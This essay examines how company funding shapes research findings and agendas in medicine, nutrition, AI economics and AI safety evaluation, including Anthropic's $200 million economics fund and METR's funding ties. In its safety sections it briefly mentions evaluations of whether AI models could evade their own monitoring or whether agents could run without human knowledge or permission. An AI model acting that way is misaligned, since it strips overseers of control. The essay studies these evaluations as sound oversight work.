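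A company can also run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. Suppose it wants to cast doubt on a new treatment and can afford to study 1,000 patients. One large study will almost certainly show that the treatment works better, leaving the company with nothing to publish. If it runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450, and the company can publish those. No journal would accept a study of one patient, but for the same reason the company does better with many small studies than with one large one. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's research is often the better strategy, since it costs less and looks less suspicious.

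The model's policymakers are rather gullible: they never ask why a particular study reached them, and they can count the same study twice if it comes from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist's influence, but the overall pattern remained. Real officials are often more suspicious, though regulators face a similar problem when they can't tell which nonprofits a company has paid to comment.

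Selective sharing leaves the research itself unchanged, so it is neither an agenda effect nor a funding effect. But it makes industrial selection more useful to a company, which can pay for more studies of a helpful kind and then publicise the most helpful ones.

### Sponsored results in medicine

Medical trials provide the best data on funding effects, because most published trials name their funders and many test similar products. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

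Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The data on side effects were too limited to support any conclusion.

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, an older review by Lexchin and colleagues (2003), reported an odds ratio of 4.05. Starting from the same 60 out of 100, that corresponds to about 86 out of 100. The effect looks much larger as an odds ratio because the outcome is common.

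Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and sponsored studies were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias came in when researchers interpreted the findings.

Some of it also came from the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. A drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than a competitor's. If companies ask easier questions than other funders do, their studies will have more favorable results, even if everyone runs and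 reports their studies perfectly. The ratio of 1.27 therefore reflects both differences in the questions companies ask and differences in what they find when they ask the same questions as other funders.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its maker paid for the trial than when its maker did not. Because the drugs being compared were the same, the choice of comparison drug can't explain this gap, which makes the study the strongest evidence of a funding effect described here. Unpublished trials accounted for an important part of the gap, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help. Registration can reveal trials that a company didn't publish, although it doesn't address trials that were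 never started.

Clinical trials favour their corporate sponsors less often when other funders also contribute. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by companies and 80.1% of those companies funded with others. Both rates are high partly because successful trials attract citations. Companies may also seek partners for riskier projects, so the difference may not be due to outside scrutiny.

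Selection could explain some of the patterns in opinion pieces. Hendlin and colleagues (2019) reviewed articles on tobacco harm reduction, the policy of moving smokers to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes. Articles without industry funding were evenly divided on the policy, while industry-funded ones were strongly in favour. The reviewers were especially concerned about letters and comments, which can sway a debate when the data don't settle it.

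### Sponsored topics in food and medicine

Evidence on agenda effects is broader but less precise. In a 2018 review, Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases for studies of how companies influence research agendas in any field, and found 36. The University of Sydney (2018) reported that in 19 of them, companies tended to favour questions about marketable products, processes or activities. The other 17, which did not find the opposite, used internal company documents, surveys and interviews to examine companies' strategies and researchers' experiences.

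This was a scoping review, which maps the available research without combining it into one estimate, so there is no figure for agenda effects to compare with the 1.27 for results. Fabbri gave typical examples in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Medical companies mostly fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies fund more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets.

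Food companies also seem to prefer explanations of obesity that don't involve food. In a separate study of projects sponsored by food companies, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* notes that the sponsors included Coca-Cola and Mars. These percentages fit the behaviour of the Coca-Cola-backed Global Energy Balance Network and show what the companies wanted to pay for. Without the same breakdown for projects with other funders, however, they don't show how far the field moved.

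Agenda effects and funding effects are easy to confuse in nutrition research. Gary Sacks and colleagues examined articles published in leading nutrition journals in 2018 and found that 13.4% had some food industry involvement. Of those, 55.6% reported findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of a sample without industry involvement. Much of this gap may come from the choice of subject. A cereal maker seldom pays for a study unrelated to cereal, whereas research without industry involvement can cover subjects such as malnutrition in hospitals, where no finding would count as favourable to a cereal maker. Rao compared industry-funded nutrition studies with others and found only 3.2% more positive findings among the industry-funded ones.

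Researchers have often complained about the alcohol industry's influence on what gets studied, but few studies have measured it. In interviews and articles collected in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, researchers say that the industry funds only certain kinds of questions and avoids important ones. The review cautions that these are views, not empirical findings.

### Useful research, public agendas and expertise

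Companies pay for much good research that might not otherwise exist. In the United States, the drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the federal government, according to Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*. Even the tobacco companies supported sound work on asbestos. This is a serious objection to claims that sponsors shift the research agenda if those claims rest on counting topics, because sponsored studies may add to other research without replacing it. A drinks company that pays for exercise studies doesn't stop anyone else from studying sugar, unless it also draws away scarce staff or university posts.

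The objection does not weaken Oostrom's result, which concerns how well drugs appear to work, not the number of trials. It is also a poor answer to industrial selection. Drug companies paid for many studies of arrhythmia drugs that would not otherwise have existed. Because those studies used the wrong test, they helped persuade doctors to prescribe drugs that killed people.

Public funders have agendas too. Members of Congress use the bills that fund the NIH to request research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups. NIH staff partly dilute these requests. For example, when Congress asked for work on Zika, the agency's call for proposals also covered many other viruses and bacteria. The government can also apply much cruder pressure. Leber (2026), in *How universities can extract themselves from the grips of corporations and Trump*, describes the Trump administration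 freezing billions of dollars in grants while demanding that universities comply with its wishes.

So a field without company money would still follow somebody's priorities. None of the food studies above compares the whole field with what other funders would have supported. But public funders have some reason to look for gaps. NIH staff told Myers that they write targeted calls to cover areas where the agency has no active grants. A company has an incentive to avoid a gap that concerns harm from its own product.

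Another defence is that companies fund what they understand. This explains much of the pattern in the 19 studies from Fabbri's review, since a drug company has the staff, data and laboratories to test drugs, and nobody should expect it to study air pollution. It explains less well why some companies paid for research far from their own business. Cigarette makers had no special knowledge of asbestos, and Coca-Cola knows more about sugar than about exercise. In both cases the research directed attention to causes of disease other than the sponsor's product, and the tobacco companies' internal documents confirm that this was their aim.

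Researchers still disagree about whether company money has shifted universities' overall research agenda. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies that found a shift towards companies' needs and others that found no significant one. Both sets of studies relied on surveys, interviews and case studies. These methods are badly suited to detecting selection effects, because people who would have studied something else may have left for lack of a grant before they could be surveyed.

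## AI company money in universities

AI research papers are better evidence than interviews, because they list the authors' employers and usually name the funders. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. (The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company's scheme to recruit friendly scientists.) More than half of the AI professors whose funding could be identified had received money from large technology companies. The sample was small, and it covered only the rich departments that companies have most reason to fund, so the share across all universities is probably lower.

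Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of AI hiring, models and papers in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), published in Science. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The share of papers at leading conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Philanthropy plays little part in these figures, but they explain why a university group might want a company's gift. Without one, the group often can't afford to work on the kind of system that people use.

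### Funding, employment and co-authorship

Counts of "industry ties" often combine company employees, professors with company grants, and professors who once wrote a paper with a company researcher. A company can tell its employees not to publish something. In 2020, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. A professor with a company grant has more freedom but may want another grant. A professor who once wrote a paper with a company researcher may have received no money from the company.

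*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked mainly at company funding, which it identified by searching papers' acknowledgements. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked only at employment, in papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) recorded funding, employment and co-authorship separately. It covered social media research rather than AI research, but made the most thorough attempt of the three to find ties that authors had not reported.

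| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 from ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Company money in the acknowledgements | 10% in 2018–2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | An author who lists a company as employer | 28% overall, over a third in 2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media, in leading journals | Funding, employment or co-authorship in the previous three to five years | 49% |

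The first two figures can both be accurate, since much of the difference between them comes from how each study defines company involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 11% of the language-processing papers in the first study, while more than a quarter of the papers in the second had a company author.

Companies funded 0.6% of AI papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about five times as many papers as companies did. The company figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing.

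The employment figures mostly reflect joint work, since about nine in ten papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere. Bosten and Kleinberg define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the paper. But they would count a professor funded entirely by Google grants as independent.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for ties between 1,210 authors and four companies: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A company tie appeared somewhere in the text of 20% of the papers, but the researchers found one for 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period.

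The 49% includes some weak ties. Co-authorship was the most common kind, so a scientist who had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee counted as tied, even if the scientist's study was about Twitter. But the search also missed company funding. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editor.

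Only 21% of the authors had any tie to a company, yet half the papers did, because companies worked repeatedly with a small group. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Scientists with six or more papers in the set almost always had a tie. Industrial selection, in which sponsors back researchers whose methods already suit them, would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out famous scientists. Prolific scientists also have more co-authors, which makes it more likely that one of them works for a company such as Meta.

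About a third of the papers with an academic editor went to one who had recent company ties, and the published papers disclosed none of these editors' ties. The researchers estimate that 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with company ties. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals print their names.

### Citations and topics

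Company-funded AI papers attract more citations. The median in Gnewuch and Ruas's data was 86, compared with 44 for papers that had only public or charitable money and 10 for papers with no outside funding. The proportional gap is larger between funded and unfunded papers than between company-funded papers and those with other funding. Companies may fund research groups that are already strong, and some of the papers they fund introduce tools that many later papers cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

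The study's best-known comparison is less reliable than the medians. It puts the share of papers with "high citation impact" at 12% for company-funded work, 4% for work with other funding and 2% for the rest. The researchers calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) This calculation favours small groups, because a group twice as large usually has an h-index less than twice as high, and the company-funded group was the smallest. The researchers also write that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. But 0.133 is the correlation, which has to be squared to give the share of variation explained, and the result is less than 2%.

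The paper's findings on insularity are also modest. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding and unfunded papers each favoured their own group by more. The work cited in company-funded papers was about three months newer on average than that cited in unfunded papers (4.79 years old against 5.03). Company-funded papers made 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. If company money has narrowed AI research, these measures show very little of it. They are also rather blunt, because a paper on making chatbots more profitable and a paper on whether chatbots mislead people could both count as language processing.

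The social media study found a clearer difference in topics. It sorted the papers into five clusters based on the works they cited. Company ties were unusually common in the cluster on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines, and rare in the cluster on platform dynamics. Platforms would presumably rather have scientists study users' mistakes than platform design, so this is the pattern we would expect if company ties influenced research topics. But the clusters contained only 31 to 82 papers each, and the scientists who study headlines may have been doing so before they had any company ties.

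None of these studies shows that company money changed what anyone studied or concluded. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest testing for this by comparing scientists' work before and after they join a company. For grants, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, but only the companies know who lost. Only one of the three studies measures company money in AI, and it ends in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic became large donors.

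### Credits, models and data

Free use of a company's models can affect research even when the company attaches no conditions. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether AI models give worse financial advice to poor people, and the test costs $5,000 per model at list prices. Comparing three companies' models would cost $15,000. If one company gives the student $5,000 in credits, the full comparison still costs $10,000, while a study of that company's model alone is free. If the student also has $5,000 in cash, the credits improve the study by adding a second model, but any study that uses the credits will include the donor's product.

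Research done with a company's donated credits doesn't necessarily flatter the company. Cheap access makes it easier to find faults in a model, so a company that hands out credits may end up with the most criticised product in the literature. It also gets a good deal of free testing. The more likely benefit is continued use, since students who have built their software around one company's model will probably keep using it after the credits run out.

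Credits can also favour some purposes over others. Anthropic's *AI for Science program* offers them for scientific projects, particularly in biology. If a laboratory uses them to analyse proteins and the work succeeds, it becomes an example of what AI is good for, even though the laboratory isn't studying Anthropic. The programme doesn't obviously suit a sociologist who wants to interview people who have lost their jobs.

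A company can end access to its models more easily than it can take back a cash grant. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that writes computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models* (2023) that scientists would no longer be able to repeat published experiments that had used Codex. OpenAI then let researchers apply to keep using the model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to stop unwelcome research, but scientists who had been ordinary customers now needed its permission. Someone planning a three-year study critical of the company might reasonably prefer a model that nobody could withdraw.

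Researchers need an AI company's permission to begin studying some questions. To learn whether people who confide in a chatbot become lonelier, a researcher would want to link their conversations to surveys taken over several months. Only the company has the conversations, and it has good privacy reasons not to share them. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for outside researchers, and the company has promised more detailed data on the use of Claude in Britain and Europe. Such data makes new studies possible, but the company still decides which variables to release and how finely to divide them.

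Social scientists worried about unequal access to data long before chatbots. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote an early warning about "a privileged set of academic researchers presiding over private data" whose results nobody else could check. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election, which gave selected academics access to its platforms, were the best-known attempt to address this. The problem may be a little less severe for AI, since anyone can buy access to most models and test them. But these tests only show how a model answers questions, while the economic effects depend on what millions of people do with the answers.

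### The Economic Futures Research Fund

Anthropic began funding outside research on AI's economic effects in 2025. Its first awards were small, at $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus advice on using the company's data and $5,000 in credits. They were meant for academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students, who had to present their findings within six months. In Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, Sarah Heck of Anthropic said she wanted the company to be as "politically agnostic" as possible in choosing whom to fund.

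In June 2026 Anthropic pledged far more, $200 million, to research AI's economic impact. The company called the sum an initial investment and announced it alongside new policy proposals (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, set out five priorities.

| Priority | Some of the projects Anthropic would fund |
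|---|---|
| Workers inside firms | Experiments comparing AI systems that staff helped to design with systems that managers imposed; tests of tax credits for keeping workers |
| Moving between jobs | Retraining; apprenticeships for professions in which AI does the junior tasks; a "fire drill" that rapidly expands a programme across a state |
| Income support | Changes to unemployment insurance; long trials of unconditional payments large enough to live on |
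| A share in AI's gains | Accounts that give people capital in advance; local dividends; comparisons of taxes on profits, capital gains, computing and automation |
| Public investment | Guaranteed jobs; posts in teaching, libraries and community health; help for places that host large AI facilities |

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will make none below $1 million. Universities and other degree-granting institutions can apply, as can independent research and policy institutes and nonprofits experienced in running large field experiments. Individuals can lead a project but can't apply on their own behalf. The fund is open to applicants worldwide, though Anthropic concedes the list of topics is "somewhat US-centric".

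The $200 million pays for six or seven grants of $30 million each, or 40 grants of $5 million. It would have covered 4,000 of the largest 2025 awards. Anthropic says it made the change because ambitious projects will do more good and because it found many small grants hard to manage. As a result, the fund no longer gives money directly to doctoral students, who are probably the easiest researchers to steer. A few large institutions will also depend on the company much more than any 2025 winner did.

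With so few grants, the list of winners will be hard to interpret, because an awkward subject could easily be missing without any bias. Suppose a tenth of the good proposals concern competition between AI companies, and the judges choose fairly among all the good ones. The chance that no grant goes to that topic is only 1.5% if they make 40 grants (0.9⁴⁰), but 48% if they make seven.

Anthropic's fund is large compared with public funding for social science. Before the recent cuts, the social, behavioural and economic sciences directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US public funder of basic research outside medicine, had roughly $300 million a year for all its fields. Its economics programme received perhaps a tenth of that. The fund equals about two-thirds of the directorate's annual budget, or six to seven years of spending by the economics programme. Anthropic gave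 no timetable, but if it spent the money evenly over four years, it would outspend the economics programme each year. Other public agencies also pay for trials of training and welfare schemes, so the fund won't dominate that work as much as these figures suggest.

Anthropic wants partners who will publish what they learn at key milestones, arguing that an early signal can be more useful than a late answer. This should make unwelcome results harder to hide. Early, uncertain findings will also circulate, and the company could publicise the encouraging ones, much as tobacco companies did with other people's studies. The agenda names no selection committee and sets no terms on who owns the data or whether Anthropic may see results before publication. Such terms usually appear in the request for proposals and the grant contract. Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page still listed no grantees in late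 November 2026.

Many of the projects would test ideas from the Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals to governments that Anthropic published in June. The company is paying outsiders to test its own policy proposals, and good results would help it promote them. But several of the ideas, including taxes on computing and automation, would cost it money. Few companies fund research on how best to tax them, and a fund designed purely for self-interest would probably have left those taxes out.

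None of the five priorities concerns competition between AI developers, such as whether a few of them can keep prices high. Nor does any concern whether governments should slow the introduction of systems that replace workers. Anthropic's in-house research agenda includes market concentration, but the question there is how unevenly other firms use AI and how that affects their prices and wages. The fund will consider ambitious proposals on other subjects, though Anthropic says it is more likely to support proposals that fit the list.

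The emphasis has also moved since 2025. The earlier research questions covered how quickly jobs were disappearing and appearing, why AI's abilities might not show up in measured productivity, and which policies would speed up adoption by small businesses. The adoption question, which had an obvious commercial use, is not among the new priorities. These mostly concern how to soften serious disruption if it comes.

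OpenAI's NextGenAI programme provides $50 million in funding, computing and credits to academics and has 15 research institutions as partners, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million. A programme like this mainly affects which tools academics use, whatever they are studying, whereas Anthropic's fund affects which questions they take up.

### Whether to take the money

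O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, asks what harm Anthropic's offer will do to the "funding-starved social sciences". Cailin O'Connor is a philosopher of science who co-wrote the simulation of selective sharing and the study of social media research. Two months earlier, she and another philosopher, Craig Callender, made the general case in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender 2026). They warn that companies can steer philosophy, as they have steered medicine, by funding only the kinds of work that suit them. Research on users' role in spreading misinformation, one of their examples, draws attention away from the platforms.

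许 (2026), in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, reported that O'Connor is also concerned about legitimacy. Respected scholars lend a company credibility. The worry about how Anthropic's fund affects the research agenda would be that economists end up knowing a lot about compensating displaced workers but very little about whether their displacement was avoidable.

The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar argument in the New York Times with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They wrote that AI companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". In a passage quoted by Matias (2026), they predicted that a world with industry money and no NSF money for social science "will skew public debate". They also complained that social scientists are leaving universities for AI companies. Grants to universities might help with this by giving people a reason to stay. In *How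 should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) also suspects that some executives are funding social science because AI has become unpopular and they want the public to accept it, but he offers no documents to support this.

*Who will fund the economic heretics* (Tax Research UK, 2026) relays the economist Stephen Kinsella's argument that AI can redirect economists' research without censorship, because their attention is limited and AI offers money, prestige and careers. Myers's findings on how much it costs to get medical researchers to change topics suggest that established scientists don't switch quite so easily. Economists have studied many of the fund's topics, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, for decades. Some applicants will probably do the research they would have done anyway and add a few pages about AI. In those cases, the fund would change the agenda less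 than its size suggests.

The main reply to these critics is that somebody has to pay for the research. Farrell himself writes that the Trump administration is cutting NSF funding for political science, economics and sociology to zero. Anthropic argues that AI could change society faster than the usual cycle of grants and publications can follow. If a trial of wage insurance can only happen with company money, refusing the money leaves governments to guess at the results. This argument is persuasive for any single grant. Across the whole field, though, the shortage of funding also makes the critics' concern more serious, because a company that is nearly the only funder has far more influence over the range of subjects than one funder among twenty, and more or less sets it. The urgency is a reason to spend the money soon, but Anthropic could do that and still let someone else choose the topics.

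In the discussion under his article with O'Connor, Callender wrote that they were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation" from companies that fund academics, though he makes an exception for cases such as tobacco and public health. Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepts that philosophers with company ties may give weak objections plenty of space and hurry past strong ones. But he thinks that most writing on AI ethics is already hostile to AI, and that the wish to please colleagues biases the subject against AI more than company money biases it in favor. Callender replied that sponsors can have influence without funding most of the research. He argued that most research on smoking and cancer had public or charitable funding, yet a small amount of industry-backed work still delayed action for years. Callender is right that a small share can matter, but neither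 he nor Kumar had measurements of which way AI ethics leans or how far company money has moved it.

In at least one case, AI money funded a study whose findings were inconvenient for its funder. Sam Altman, who had long been interested in a guaranteed income, helped to fund a trial that gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The payments alone came to $36 million, more than Anthropic's usual maximum, so there is some justification for very large grants. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. The researchers published this finding even though opponents of a guaranteed income could quote it. The trial is much less reassuring about research agendas, because it tested a remedy that Altman already favoured.

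## AI company money in safety research and model evaluation

People who study whether the newest AI models are dangerous have fewer alternatives to AI company support than a university economist, who can turn down Anthropic's money and still study unemployment. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and evaluators test whether a model can do things such as help someone build a weapon or get around its own monitoring. Many of these jobs are at the companies that make the models. Only those companies can let an outsider test a model before its release, and a bad result may force them to delay a product or pay for extra safeguards.

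The independent part of the field is also tiny. One of its best-known organisations is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Its 2025 operating budget was $8.2 million, according to an automatically generated Impala profile, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. One of the largest grants from Anthropic's economics fund would cover that budget for more than three years. In a field this small, one large donor has a strong influence on which groups exist.

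### Where the money comes from

Some funding for model evaluation comes directly from AI companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated" for their work, as they are in larger and older industries.

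Companies also pay for fellowships. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* listing advertises four-month positions at the company, starting in January 2027, for people trained in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, at $100,000 to $167,000 each. OpenAI announced its best-known grants to outside safety researchers, now ended, in December 2023, offering $10 million for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Five months later, it dissolved its in-house team working on that problem.

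OpenAI's giving in this field has since moved to its foundation. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI resilience as one of its three priority programmes and describes it as support for "practical technical solutions" that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. When the foundation announced its $25 billion commitment, it did not specify the split between resilience and health. If even a tenth of the $1 billion it planned to give in 2026 went to resilience, that would be 12 times METR's 2025 budget.

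The largest established donor is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It is not a company or a company's foundation, and mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given about $7 billion to all its causes, which include global health and farm animals, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so part of this giving is equity-linked.

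Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, shows how much one organisation can depend on Coefficient. Epoch's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient's donations since June 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the total for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, so Coefficient's share of its income is a little lower.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quoted Coefficient as conceding that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other donors to correct its blind spots. But many of the most likely new donors work at Anthropic. Transformer points out that if they give their money to Coefficient to distribute, there will be more donors and the same people will still choose the grantees.

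*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" because so much of the new wealth is in AI shares. If share prices halved, evaluators might have to lay people off even though the models were no safer. That would reduce scrutiny regardless of what the evaluators had found.

### Topics, jobs and things left unsaid

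Donors can affect which problems researchers work on. A researcher might ask how to stop today's models from deceiving their users, who should pay when a model causes harm, or whether companies should stop training more powerful models for a while. A company can use a good answer about deception within weeks, but answers about liability or a pause could cost it a great deal of money. A donor who owns shares in the company therefore has some financial reason to prefer the technical question. A donor might also prefer it because they think technical work is more likely to succeed.

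Critics suspect a financial motive. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, arguing for approaches that help companies reduce risks without slowing them down. However, a funder might reject a campaign group because it doubts the group's methods. Coefficient's interest in AI safety also predates Anthropic, so the Anthropic shares can't explain its original priorities, though they may have affected which ones it kept. Coefficient's rejected applications would be much better evidence than Elmore's accusation.

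Anthropic's fellowship has a narrower agenda, as expected of a job at the company. All five of its sample projects involve building tests, tasks or datasets for AI models. A legal scholar, for example, would assemble datasets on law relevant to AI policy. This work could be useful, but a scholar who spends four months improving Claude's grasp of liability law has less time to study whether Anthropic should be liable.

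In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers by topic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered three topics: models deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designing AI systems to be safe from the start. Delaney, Guest and Williams didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to fill these gaps. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misbehaving models, so the prediction was at least partly wrong.

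That count covers technical papers by company authors. It excludes research that companies or Coefficient paid outsiders to do, as well as any research on liability or slowing development.

Hiring probably steers the field more directly. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies and has to compete with those companies' pay. METR's 2025 budget was about $234,000 per employee for all expenses, including rent. This figure is rough because it uses a more recent headcount of about 35. Anthropic's fellows will earn the equivalent of $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay alone.

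Someone who may later want a job at an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it now. That person may be the best-qualified evaluator available, and a rule against hiring anyone with company ties would leave few people who understand how the models work. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy can also train people whom regulators might later hire. He said that the independent organisations Coefficient supports, such as Redwood, "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

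Finally, an evaluator may be afraid to speak openly. METR describes this pressure unusually frankly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR let each company withdraw quietly any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR also let companies redact such information, and challenged relatively few redactions. It wrote that its need for good working relationships affected both decisions.

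METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful auditor with no relationship to protect might omit such claims too. A company's ability to withdraw without disclosure is more troubling, because readers know that four companies finished the project but can't tell whether a fifth started it. METR stands by its conclusions and points out that the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. The pressure it describes came from the companies' control over access, and would exist even if every donor to METR had sold their AI shares.

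### The dispute over METR and Tarbell

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Anthropic began giving such access in October, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work with the company's internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

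The proposal drew attention to METR's funding. On 14 September the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that METR depends on donors who hold Anthropic shares, and that the same donors fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters covering AI. He wrote that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll". Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Judging the charge means asking separately whether a financial tie exists, whether it gives METR or Tarbell a reason to favour Anthropic, and whether it has changed anything they published.

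METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Barnes had earlier described METR as open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept credits from AI companies, which it calls "significant free tokens". Gyges thinks they are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free use for that purpose is no more a gift than an accountant's access to the books. But the tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering are a subsidy, and Barnes says that several companies provide tokens even when METR isn't evaluating anything. Valuing this subsidy at list prices would show how much METR would have to raise if a company withdrew it.

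METR's tie to Moskovitz is indirect. Coefficient does not appear on METR's public list of supporters, though the list is not exhaustive. According to Gyges, Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. The $10 million is more than METR's operating budget for 2025.

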